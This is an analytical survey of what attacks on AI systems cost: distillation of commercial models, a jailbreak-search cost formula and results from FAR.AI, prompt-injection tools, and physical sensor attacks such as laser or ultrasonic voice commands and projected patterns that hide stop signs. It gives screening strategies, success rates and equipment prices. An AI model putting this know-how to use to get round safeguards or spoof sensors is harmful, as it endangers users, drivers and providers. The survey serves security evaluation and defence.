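Zhang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original, and reached an average success rate of 95%. That threshold is easy to pass when all the conversations look alike. The medical questions followed a fixed format, so the questions in the best-matching recordings were already 94% similar in meaning to the victim's. The rest of the attack raised this to 96% at most. For legal questions, it raised similarity from 47% to between 54% and 58%.

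Preparing the attack for more varied conversations also costs more. When the researchers increased the number of legal topics from 10 to 100, they collected 80,000 samples and their API bill rose from $40 to $1,000. The reported costs do not include recording the victim's traffic, which the attacker must also do, for example on a public network. The researchers did not try to reconstruct conversations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's own chatbots, which pad their packets.

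### Training a model on another model's answers

Most people who want another model's abilities do not need its parameters, because they can send it questions and train their own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, the original model the teacher, and the imitator the student. The token bill is the cost of one question and its answer multiplied by the number of examples.

Extraction from a language model can cost very little. In *MapSteal* (2026), 40 pairs of medical questions and answers cost $0.26. At that rate, the study's usual budget of about 500 pairs would come to roughly $3.25. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes the threat as an attacker sending a few thousand queries for tens of dollars.

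Copying a wider range of abilities takes far more text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Priced entirely as output, that many tokens would cost $160,000 from GPT-6.2 Astra, $40,000 from GPT-6.2 Sol and $15,000 from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Batch rates would halve these amounts.

Sometimes only the number of exchanges is public. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when estimating the size of campaigns that Anthropic reported against its Claude models. On that assumption, 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, so the estimated cost varies by a factor of 2.5 even at a fixed price per token. Interconnects expects a campaign of this size to have a negligible effect on a leading company's next model,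 although the upper figure is close to the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Both can be right, because the same text may greatly improve a small model on mathematics and barely change a large model that is already good at it.

The gain also depends on how it is measured. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. The table shows the share of problems Llama solved on two mathematics tests. MATH is the harder of the two.

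| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Compared with training on final answers alone, training on worked solutions raised the student model's score by about 50 percentage points on the easier test but only one to five points on the harder one. The student may have learned mainly to write out its steps, which helps with problems it is already capable of solving.

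*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found a similar limit with a different method, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher guides it token by token. Training made the student more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but at most an eighth of the improvement came from problems it had failed on every one of 32 to 48 attempts before training.

Larger students keep more of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI lists these scores for DeepSeek-R1 and students of different sizes. AIME is another mathematics test, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

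| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's ability as measured on MATH but 36% as measured on AIME, so testing only on MATH would overstate how much it kept. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

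Part of the reason is that imitation covers only some of the training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer who uses distillation, explains that companies mostly use a teacher's answers to get a model started. The largest gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results. The teacher's answers cannot replace this step, so the student's developer has to pay for the computing it requires.

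The training itself can be cheap at a small scale. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), simple training on a teacher's answers took 9.8 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, while a method that also used the student's own answers took 196.8 hours. At $2 an hour, these would cost about $20 and $394. Both figures are for a single pass through the training data, and a developer may need several attempts. A teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse for reasons that are hard to predict, according to Interconnects, so *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends checking that the student has improved on its original performance before looking for a stronger teacher.

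The attacker also needs good prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes how many queries an attacker can afford from how many different prompts the attacker has. Sending 1,000 prompts ten times each costs about as much as sending 10,000 different prompts once, but covers fewer topics. For a specialised subject, writing or buying the prompts could cost more than getting the answers.

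A user who only wants cheaper answers may not need to train a model. In *D-Skill* (2026), software compared how a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model handled 99 spreadsheet tasks and wrote instructions for the weaker one. This cost $3.28 and closed 83% of the performance gap between the models. The weaker model cost 0.35 cents per task with the instructions, compared with about 2.9 cents for the stronger one, so the savings covered the $3.28 after about 130 tasks. But the user still has to pay OpenAI for every task and loses the benefit if OpenAI withdraws the weaker model.

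## The expected cost of breaking a language model's safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that block such requests or the answers to them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. The search is a fixed cost, after which the attacker pays only for the tokens each question uses.

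Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) how much an attacker should expect to spend before finding one universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. They publish the whole formula, so readers can check each part of the estimate.

### What FAR.AI tested

The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and randomly combined these into 1,000 candidates. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, built another 500 by hand. The five domains were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

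Trying every candidate on all 360 harmful requests would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers worked in stages. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tested it on another 24 in that domain, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

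| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among the expert's 500 | Spending per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These counts include every candidate that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's candidates succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. The dollar figures cover only the random search, not the expert's time.

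### The formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who picks candidates at random, tries each on a few requests, drops the weak ones and tests the rest thoroughly. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The estimated cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt is the average cost of the tokens in one prompt and its answer, at the model's API prices. Long answers raise this average and short refusals lower it.

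The number of attempts per candidate depends on how many candidates survive the first screen, which takes eight attempts. A survivor needs 103 attempts in all, so the average is

8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

where *s* is the share of candidates that survive. The screen requires four successes out of eight. A candidate that works on 75% of requests passes it about 97% of the time, while one that works on 20% passes about 6% of the time.

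A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest sample that can separate a candidate with an 85% success rate from one with 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one. The formula then sets a more lenient pass mark of 78 successes, which a candidate with a true rate of 75% would reach almost half the time. Timm and colleagues partly compensate for this by giving borderline candidates less weight. A candidate that worked on 75% of requests in their tests counts as roughly a third of a jailbreak, and one that worked on 80% counts as almost a whole one.

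The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number of jailbreaks in it, after this marking down.

The last factor is for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues measure how far two candidates overlap by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number of different blocks in the two together. If *n* equally reliable jailbreaks have an average overlap of *r*, the correction works out to

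1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*

so it is 1 when the jailbreaks have nothing in common and *n* when they are all the same.

Here is an invented example. An attempt costs $0.05, and 10% of candidates survive the screen, so the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. Two candidates in a pool of 100 are universal jailbreaks, so the attacker tries 50 on average. The two share half their building blocks, which makes the correction 1.5. The estimate is

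$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 = $65.63

or about $66.

An attacker who draws candidates at random until one works will try 50 on average and spend about $44, whether or not the successful ones resemble each other, so the correction does not reflect anything this attacker would pay. Timm and colleagues add it because they consider a model with ten separate weaknesses more exposed than a model with one weakness that appears in ten forms. This is a reasonable way to rate safeguards, but it can raise the estimated cost well above what an attacker would spend. If all 100 candidates in the example worked and had an average overlap of 0.1, the correction would be 10.9, although the attacker would succeed on the first try.

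### Two prices for Grok 4.5

The researchers spent about $3,650 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks, counting those in any domain, for an average of $58 each. The formula gives higher costs, between $102 and $206, for an attacker who wants one jailbreak in a particular domain. The table lists these costs both for an attacker who uses the screen and for a "blind" attacker who skips it and tests every candidate 103 times.

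| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry is ">$14,200".

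The choice of domain explains only part of the difference. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone, about a ninth of the $206 in the table. In a simple random search, the two kinds of price would be about the same. If 1,000 candidates cost $1 each to test and 20 of them work, the average price is $50 per jailbreak, and an attacker can expect to spend about the same to find the first. The gap in the cyber domain must therefore come mostly from the adjustments in the formula, probably the correction for near-duplicates.

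The two measures also rank Grok's domains differently. Cyber is the cheapest domain to break by the average but the most expensive of the four broken domains by the formula. This could happen if the random search found many cyber jailbreaks that were versions of the same few ideas.

In the technical report, $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and the researchers found no jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that was universal in biology. These results don't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested".

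### When no attack works

If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero, so Timm and colleagues use the statistical rule of three. After *n* attempts with no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. With 1,000 random candidates, that is 0.3%, or one in 333. They use the cost of testing 333 candidates, which they put at $14,200, as a lower bound.

They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. But the rule gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker can succeed much sooner. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of finding one within the first 333, for less than $14,200.

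The bound also applies only to random combinations of these 67 building blocks. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so a success rate just under 0.3% would leave about 300,000 that work. The researchers excluded all methods that repeatedly query the target and adapt to its answers. Such methods might find a jailbreak for less money, or one outside the pool.

The bound is the same for every model, which is odd because the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. A model with cheaper answers should have a lower bound. Claude Fable 5's might be particularly low. When the researchers sent it the harmful requests without any jailbreak, its provider's filters rejected all of them before the model wrote anything, and an attempt that ends there incurs little or no charge for output tokens.

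The bound also stays at $14,200 whether or not the attacker uses the screen. If $14,200 is the right bound for an attacker who tests every candidate 103 times, the bound for one who drops each candidate after eight attempts should be about $1,100. That is still five to eleven times the cost of breaking Grok in the domains where it failed, but far less than the hundredfold gap in FAR.AI's summary. Timm and colleagues do not explain either point, but they may have applied one ceiling to all the models.

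Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, show how refusals can distort a cost figure. They gave models puzzles from hacking competitions and divided the bill by the number solved. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle, at $0.42, although it solved only 9.4% of them. It refused 106 of its 117 attempts, which kept the bill to $1.55. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 each, so it is the better choice for someone who needs most of the puzzles solved.

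The same study shows that an average can hide the cost of the last few successes. Raising the spending limit per puzzle from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the number of puzzles DeepSeek V4 Flash solved from the equivalent of 29.7 to 33.7, and the average cost per solution from $1.03 to $1.45. The four extra solutions added $18.45 to the total cost, or about $4.60 each.

### How far the settings move the price

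The screen has the largest effect on Timm and colleagues' prices. The next table shows the median cost across the five domains for different numbers of screening attempts.

| Screening attempts per candidate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $925 | $3,300 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (used for the main results) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

Screening each candidate with even one attempt removes most of the cost, because it eliminates most of the candidates that hardly ever work. With 30 attempts per candidate, screening becomes the main expense. An attacker who screened with three attempts instead of eight would save about a quarter of the cost.

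The cost is also roughly proportional to the size of the thorough test, which the researchers varied from 21 to 441 attempts. Someone who needs only one usable answer, and doesn't care whether the method works on 75% or 85% of requests, could avoid most of this cost.

In one test, the estimated cost falls when the researchers require a universal jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests. Fewer candidates meet the higher standard, so the search takes longer. But the required sample size also falls, from about 142 attempts for a 60% standard to 25 for 90%, and this saving outweighs the longer search. The lower estimate does not mean that a more reliable jailbreak is cheaper to find, so estimates for different standards are not comparable.

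In all of these tests, Grok is the cheapest to break, Gemini comes next, and Claude and GPT remain at the bound. The ranking is therefore better supported than any of the dollar amounts.

The software that judges the answers makes errors that probably inflate the prices. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so many good candidates may have failed the test. The miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar, so the errors are unlikely to change their order.

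Other omissions make the prices too low. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they warn that for anyone else the figures are a relative comparison, not an absolute price. They also leave out the labour of collecting the building blocks and writing the software, and they assume that the provider never closes the attacker's account.

It also counts only the cost of the target model's tokens, leaving out the three automated judges that scored every answer. In *AutoRISE* (2026), in which an AI agent developed its own attack strategies, three judges also scored every answer and accounted for 54–72% of the bill. If judging took a similar share here, Grok's $102 for the chemical domain would rise to between $220 and $360.

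### Spreading preparation over many targets

AutoRISE cost $115.85 to develop, in two runs that took about 15 hours, and testing the finished strategies on another model cost $1 to $3. If each test costs $2, the average total cost per model is about $118 when one model is tested and $13.60 when ten are. Dividing a preparation cost among the targets in this way is called amortising it.

*S1-Evo* (2026) amortises the cost of an attack that uses a language model to rewrite texts so that another model makes the wrong decision about them. The cost per target is

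tokens used on the target + preparation tokens ÷ number of targets

S1-Evo used an average of 687 tokens per target, or 1,091 including each target's share of the preparation. PAIR-jev, which has no preparation, used 1,195. With about a fifth fewer targets, the two methods would have used the same number of tokens per target. But S1-Evo succeeded 72% of the time and PAIR-jev 28%, so they used about 1,500 and 4,300 tokens per success. At those rates, S1-Evo would still use fewer tokens per success with far fewer targets. These figures exclude the tokens used by the model under attack.

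The number of cases matters more in *PISmith* (2026), a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The researchers trained an attacking model with 15,000 queries to the target model, after which each case took ten queries. A search method called PAIR needs no training and took 43.8 queries per case. For the study's 1,700 cases, the total is 32,000 queries with the trained attacker and about 74,500 with PAIR.

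The trained attack saves queries only when the attacker has more than about 444 cases. For 100 cases, it would need 16,000 queries and PAIR 4,380, though PAIR would succeed less often. Preparation will tend to reduce the number of queries for researchers who test hundreds of cases, but it may increase the number for a criminal with a single target.

### Subscriptions and rented hardware

The price of the same tokens also depends on how the attacker pays for them. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts the preparation cost of PIMiner, an automated prompt-injection attack, at about $20. This figure excludes the cost of the model that devised the attacks, because the researchers ran it on a Claude Code subscription. They note that without the subscription, this model would account for most of the cost.

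*AgentDiscover* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for better algorithms, also used subscriptions, but it priced every recorded token at the published rate and called the totals estimates, not invoices. The PIMiner figure is closer to what an attacker with a subscription would pay on top of the monthly fee. List prices are more useful for comparing attacks, because a reader can't tell how much of someone's monthly allowance an attack used.

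Estimates based on list prices also need adjusting for caching, which covered about 80% of the input to PIMiner's attacking model. At OpenAI's November 2026 rates, pricing all of that input as uncached would overstate its cost about fourfold.

A price that looks complete may cover only one part of an attack. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists costs of about $0.0001 per sample for an earlier method, but these cover only the model that writes the final text. The researchers explain that the records for earlier methods do not allow a comparison of total costs. *AMT-X* (2026) reports $0.067 per attack, including $0.020 for the attacking model and $0.046 for the target, so counting only the attacking model would have left out more than two-thirds of the total.

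For models on local hardware, *AutoPI* (2026) compares prompt-injection attacks by the GPU time their tokens require. In one set of tests, an attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds with AutoPI and 14.4 with PIMiner, so allowing each the same number of attempts would have given PIMiner 24 times as much GPU time.

*AIProver* (2026), a study of automated mathematical proofs, converts GPU time into dollars using Amazon's list price for an H100, which was $6.88 per hour on September 24, 2026. The study reserved two GPUs for three days on a shared cluster that does not charge in dollars, and it priced all 144 hours, including any idle time, at $990.72. At the same rate, PIMiner's 14.4 seconds would cost 2.8 cents and AutoPI's 0.6 seconds about a tenth of a cent. The 150 GPU hours used to reconstruct encrypted conversations would cost $1,032, compared with $300 at the $2 rate assumed earlier.

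### Counting computation

Some researchers measure effort instead of money. *TRACE* (2026) takes the effort per success against a defended model, in any unit such as queries, and divides it by the same figure for an undefended model. Suppose an attack takes 10 queries and succeeds half the time without a defence, and takes 20 queries and succeeds 10% of the time with it. The effort per success rises from 20 queries to 200, so the defence scores 10. A price change that affects both models equally leaves this score unchanged.

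Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They argue that this count does not depend on the type of GPU and that it puts very different attacks on one scale. Processing a text takes roughly

2 × parameters × tokens

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 3.5 trillion for 250 tokens. The researchers add up the operations of the target, the judge and any attacking model, and record the average total per request at the point where half the requests have succeeded.

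The table shows results for two attacks on small open models, with a limit of ten steps. One attack uses the target's gradients and the other fills in ready-made templates.

| Model | Gradient attack, trillion operations | Success rate | Template attack, trillion operations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
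| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

The two attacks have similar success rates on the smallest model, but the gradient attack needs more than twice as much computation. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it needs almost 18 times as much and fails more often.

Extra safety training made the Qwen3 model slightly more expensive to break with templates but made the gradient attack more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues set the cost to infinity when an attack never reaches 50% success. That infinite cost depends on the ten-step limit, and an attack that stops at 49% gets the same value as one that never works. FAR.AI's bound at least reflects how many candidates the researchers tried.

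A larger model also scores as more robust simply because it takes more computing to run. Under the gradient attack, the 7-billion-parameter model costs 20 times as much to break as the smallest one, but it has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the difference comes from its size. The extra computing matters to attackers who run the model themselves, but someone who attacks a hosted model pays the provider's price per token, which may not rise in proportion to the number of parameters.

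Some of the totals are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer, so judging one answer should take about 32 trillion operations. That is more than the reported total of 8.2 trillion for the template attack on the smallest model.

For 200 requests, the gradient attack took 3 to 10 GPU hours and the template attack took 0.5 to 1. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the cost per request is roughly 3 to 10 cents for the gradient attack and at most one cent for the template attack.

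## Equipment lists for physical attacks

A physical attack changes what a camera or microphone picks up, for example to make a car miss a stop sign or a smart speaker obey a stranger outside the window. Most of the reported cost is equipment, which researchers list in a bill of materials. Published prices range from less than $3 to more than $44,000, partly because the attacks differ and partly because researchers leave different items off their lists.

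### From a list of parts to a cost per attack

*Light Commands* (2020) includes an unusually detailed equipment list. The microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as well as sound, so a laser whose brightness follows a recorded voice has much the same effect on them as a person speaking. The researchers carried out the attack first with laboratory equipment and then with consumer parts.

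| Part | Laboratory version | Cheap version |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | – | $18 for three laser pointers |
| Driver, which controls the laser's current | $1,500 | $300 |
| Headphone amplifier | $30 | $30 |
| Laptop to play the recording | already owned | already owned |

The cheap version costs $348 without the laptop and sent commands to a Google Home speaker 15 metres away. Focusing the beam with a telephoto lens extended the range to 110 metres. The $348 does not include that lens, or the geared tripod head and telescope that the researchers used to aim from a bell tower at a speaker in another building.

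The driver, amplifier and pointers are reusable, so the attacker buys them once. A sticker on a road sign is a consumable, because the next sign needs another one. The laptop is effectively borrowed from the laboratory, and an attacker without one would have to buy it. The cost per attack is then

equipment ÷ number of attacks + consumables per attack + labour per attack

Excluding consumables and labour, the laser kit costs $348 per attack if used once and about $35 if used ten times. If aiming takes an hour at an assumed $50, total labour costs exceed the price of the kit from the seventh attack. Both calculations assume that the attacker recovers the kit after each attack. If the police find it after the first, the equipment cost for that attack is the full $348.

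The equipment also stops working beyond a certain distance. The researchers sent 40 commands to a Google Home Mini from each of three distances, using a stronger laser than the one in the cheap kit. It recognised 39 at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. The cost per success therefore rises by almost half between 20 and 25 metres, and at 27 metres paying for more attempts would not help.

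Even after a speaker recognises a command to open a door, the attacker may need a PIN. One smart lock required a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses. Each guess took 13 seconds, so trying every four-digit code would take 36 hours. If someone has to stay with the laser, their labour at $50 an hour would come to $1,800, five times the price of the kit.

*DolphinAttack* (2017) has a much shorter list. The attack uses ultrasound, which people cannot hear but many microphones convert into an ordinary voice signal. An amplifier, a small ultrasonic speaker and a battery cost less than $3, not counting the phone that drives them. This kit worked from up to 27 centimetres away. The longest range in the study, 175 centimetres, came instead from a bench set-up with a signal generator and a specialised speaker. Even the bench set-up had to be within about 10 centimetres of some phones.

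A signal generator may not be necessary, however. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) used a laptop, a consumer amplifier and a tweeter to open the camera on a phone two metres away.

Background noise can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, but the equipment stays the same. In the *DolphinAttack* tests, an ultrasonic command to turn on airplane mode worked on a smartwatch every time with recorded office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% of the time with street noise. At the street-noise rate, an attacker would need more than three attempts per success on average.

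### The price of a bright enough projector

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected a pattern of coloured squares onto a stop sign so that image-recognition software no longer recognised it. Unlike a sticker, a projection leaves nothing behind, and the attacker can switch it on for one particular car.

The researchers first projected 27 plain colours onto the sign and filmed the results. A projector can produce fewer colours on a sign than a printer can, because the red paint turns most of them into shades of red. The researchers trained a small network to predict what the camera would record for any projected colour. They then used simulated road scenes with different distances, angles and brightness to adjust a 25-by-25 grid of squares until the target model stopped detecting a stop sign.

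This preparation takes little time or money. Filming the colours and training the small network each took less than two minutes. Computing a pattern for one of the target models took less than ten minutes on a single GPU, which would cost at most about 33 cents at $2 an hour. But the researchers already had complete copies of the models they attacked, and this figure excludes the cost of obtaining a copy.

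The experimenters projected the patterns onto a real stop sign in a lecture theatre, using a $1,500 office projector two metres away. It put about 800 lux on the sign (lux measures the light falling on a surface). They then filmed the sign from different distances and angles and counted the frames in which each model missed it. Yolov3 and Mask-RCNN detect objects in a whole scene, while Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN classify a sign already cropped from the picture.

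| Target model | Frames missed at 120 lux of other light | At 300 lux | At 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolov3 | 100% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask-RCNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| Lisa-CNN | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |

Lovisotto and colleagues give the light level at sunset as about 40 lux under cloud and 400 lux under a clear sky. A sunny day has about 18,000 lux.

The attack fails in bright light because the camera shortens its exposure, from 33 milliseconds per frame at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. This cuts the effect of the projector's light on the picture to about a quarter. To restore the effect, the attacker needs a brighter projector or has to move closer.

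Projecting from farther away also costs more, because the light spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a stronger projector costing $3,200 could still put 800 lux on the sign from up to 7.5 metres away, and one costing $44,379 could do so from up to 13 metres. The attacker would therefore pay 14 times as much for 1.7 times the distance. The $3,200 figure is somewhat uncertain, because they give the same price for two different projectors.

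The next table extends their calculation to brighter surroundings, on the assumption that the projector must supply 800 lux for every 120 lux of other light.

| Other light on the sign | Projector light needed | Range for $1,500 | Range for $3,200 | Range for $44,379 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 800 lux | 2 m | 7.5 m | 13 m |
| 300 lux | 2,000 lux | 1.3 m | 4.7 m | 8.2 m |
| 600 lux | 4,000 lux | 0.9 m | 3.4 m | 5.8 m |
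| 18,000 lux | 120,000 lux | 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 1.1 m |

An attacker five metres from the sign can use the $3,200 projector in 120 lux of ambient light but needs the $44,379 one in 600 lux. In sunshine, even the most expensive projector would have to be about a metre from the sign. These figures assume more projected light than some targets require, since 800 lux from the projector still fooled Yolov3 and Lisa-CNN almost every time in 300 lux of ambient light.

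A pattern made for one model may be useless against another. At 120 lux, the pattern made for Yolov3 fooled Mask-RCNN in 73% of frames and Gtsrb-CNN in none. It also fooled Google's image service in every frame tested, but in only 24% at 600 lux. When Gtsrb-CNN was the target, retraining it on altered pictures cut the attack's success at 120 lux from nearly 100% to 20%, so the same projector would cost about five times as much per success. Retraining lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.4 percentage points.

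Lovisotto and colleagues also tried the attack on a private road shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. They reused the patterns from the lecture theatre and filmed the sign with a phone in a car moving at 10 to 15 km/h. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The models did not control the car's steering or brakes, so the test did not show how a vehicle would react.

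The $1,500 covers only the projector, and an attacker at the roadside would also need power, a stand and a camera to film the colours. Someone who just wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it for almost nothing, so the projector is worth its price only to an attacker who needs to choose when to attack or whom.

### Prints, phantoms and lasers

*SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the best guide to prices for most other physical attacks. It reviews 71 papers and sorts equipment into three bands: under $100, $100 to $1,000, and over $1,000.

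Printed attacks are among the cheapest. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled the system in a commercial car. Other researchers have fooled face recognition with coloured glasses frames. The attacker has to compute a pattern for each pair of glasses, so the preparation can cost more than the printing.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a nineteenth-century optical illusion to attack face recognition. Unlike in an earlier attack that projected patterns onto people's faces, the attacker does not need access to the model or to the person being impersonated, and does not have to compute a pattern for each target.

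Projected "phantoms" need similarly simple equipment. The attacker shows a camera an ordinary-looking picture of a sign, lane marking or pedestrian, and the software treats it as real. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested phantoms on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance system. When they added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for an eighth of a second, the Tesla stopped in the road. This version needs no projector, but the attacker has to buy advertising time or break into the billboard's computer.

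Attackers also risk being caught. In an earlier version of the work, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) suggest that nobody had yet seen such attacks outside research because they could expose the attacker's identity. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone carried the projector, which added to the equipment cost but lowered this risk because the attacker did not have to stand by the road.

Two newer studies also use pictures that look real to a camera. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector casts false lane lines onto a test track, starting five seconds into the run. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses images that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint. In a driving simulator, they succeeded every time within 7 to 8 metres in sunny and cloudy conditions, and 50–100% of the time within 4 to 7 metres in the evening and at night. If these results held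 outdoors, daylight would not be the obstacle it is for projectors. Simulator tests cannot measure the cost of making a working image and placing it on a road.

Lidar, which many self-driving cars use to measure distances, sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. To create a false obstacle, an attacker detects a pulse and fires one back after a chosen delay. Xu and colleagues price the light detector at about $1, the laser at $20 and its driver at $150, for a total of $171. That total excludes the delay generator, which is the size of a microwave oven and costs thousands of dollars more, so a laboratory that already owns one can report a much lower cost than a laboratory that has to buy it.

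Simpler equipment may be enough for a cruder attack. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), researchers in 2015 used two transceivers costing $49.90 in total to make a vehicle's computer detect a large object and start emergency braking. The same survey mentions a 2019 study that found lidar harder to fool when machine learning identified the objects, so the $49.90 figure may not reflect the cost of attacking a newer car.

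*SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses lasers to make a vehicle misjudge its position. In tests on real ground vehicles, the error exceeded 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, for all three positioning methods. The attackers first calculate where along a route the vehicle is most vulnerable, so they probably have to repeat part of the preparation for each new route.

The table compares these attacks with the earlier ones. "Typical" marks a price band from Xu and colleagues for that kind of equipment.

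| Attack and source | Year | Parts in the price | Price | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed signs, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | 2019 | printed sign | under $100 (typical) | – | consistently fooled a commercial car's system |
| Pattern projected onto a sign, Lovisotto and colleagues | 2020 | projector | $1,500 | 2 m | 97–100% of frames at 120 lux |
| Phantom sign from a drone, *MobilBye* | 2019 | projector | $100–$1,000 (typical) | – | fooled a Mobileye system in a moving car |
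| Lidar relay, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* | 2015 | two transceivers | $49.90 | – | started emergency braking |
| False position from lidar, *SLAMSpoof* | 2025 | laser equipment | over $1,000 (typical) | – | errors above 4.2 m |
| False echo for a parking sensor, Xu and colleagues | 2022 | Arduino circuit board | $20 | 2 m | false obstacle |
| Laser into a microphone, *Light Commands* | 2020 | pointers, driver, amplifier | $348 | 15 m | commands recognised |
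| Ultrasound into a microphone, *DolphinAttack* | 2017 | amplifier, speaker, battery | under $3 | 27 cm | commands recognised |

The bands are rough, and one based on laboratory equipment can be far too high for an attacker who finds a cheaper substitute. Xu and colleagues put inaudible voice commands in the top band, over $1,000, because of the signal generator, although *DolphinAttack* had already sent such commands with $3 of parts and a phone. They also say a common laser pointer costs hundreds of dollars, while *Light Commands* used pointers that cost $6 each.

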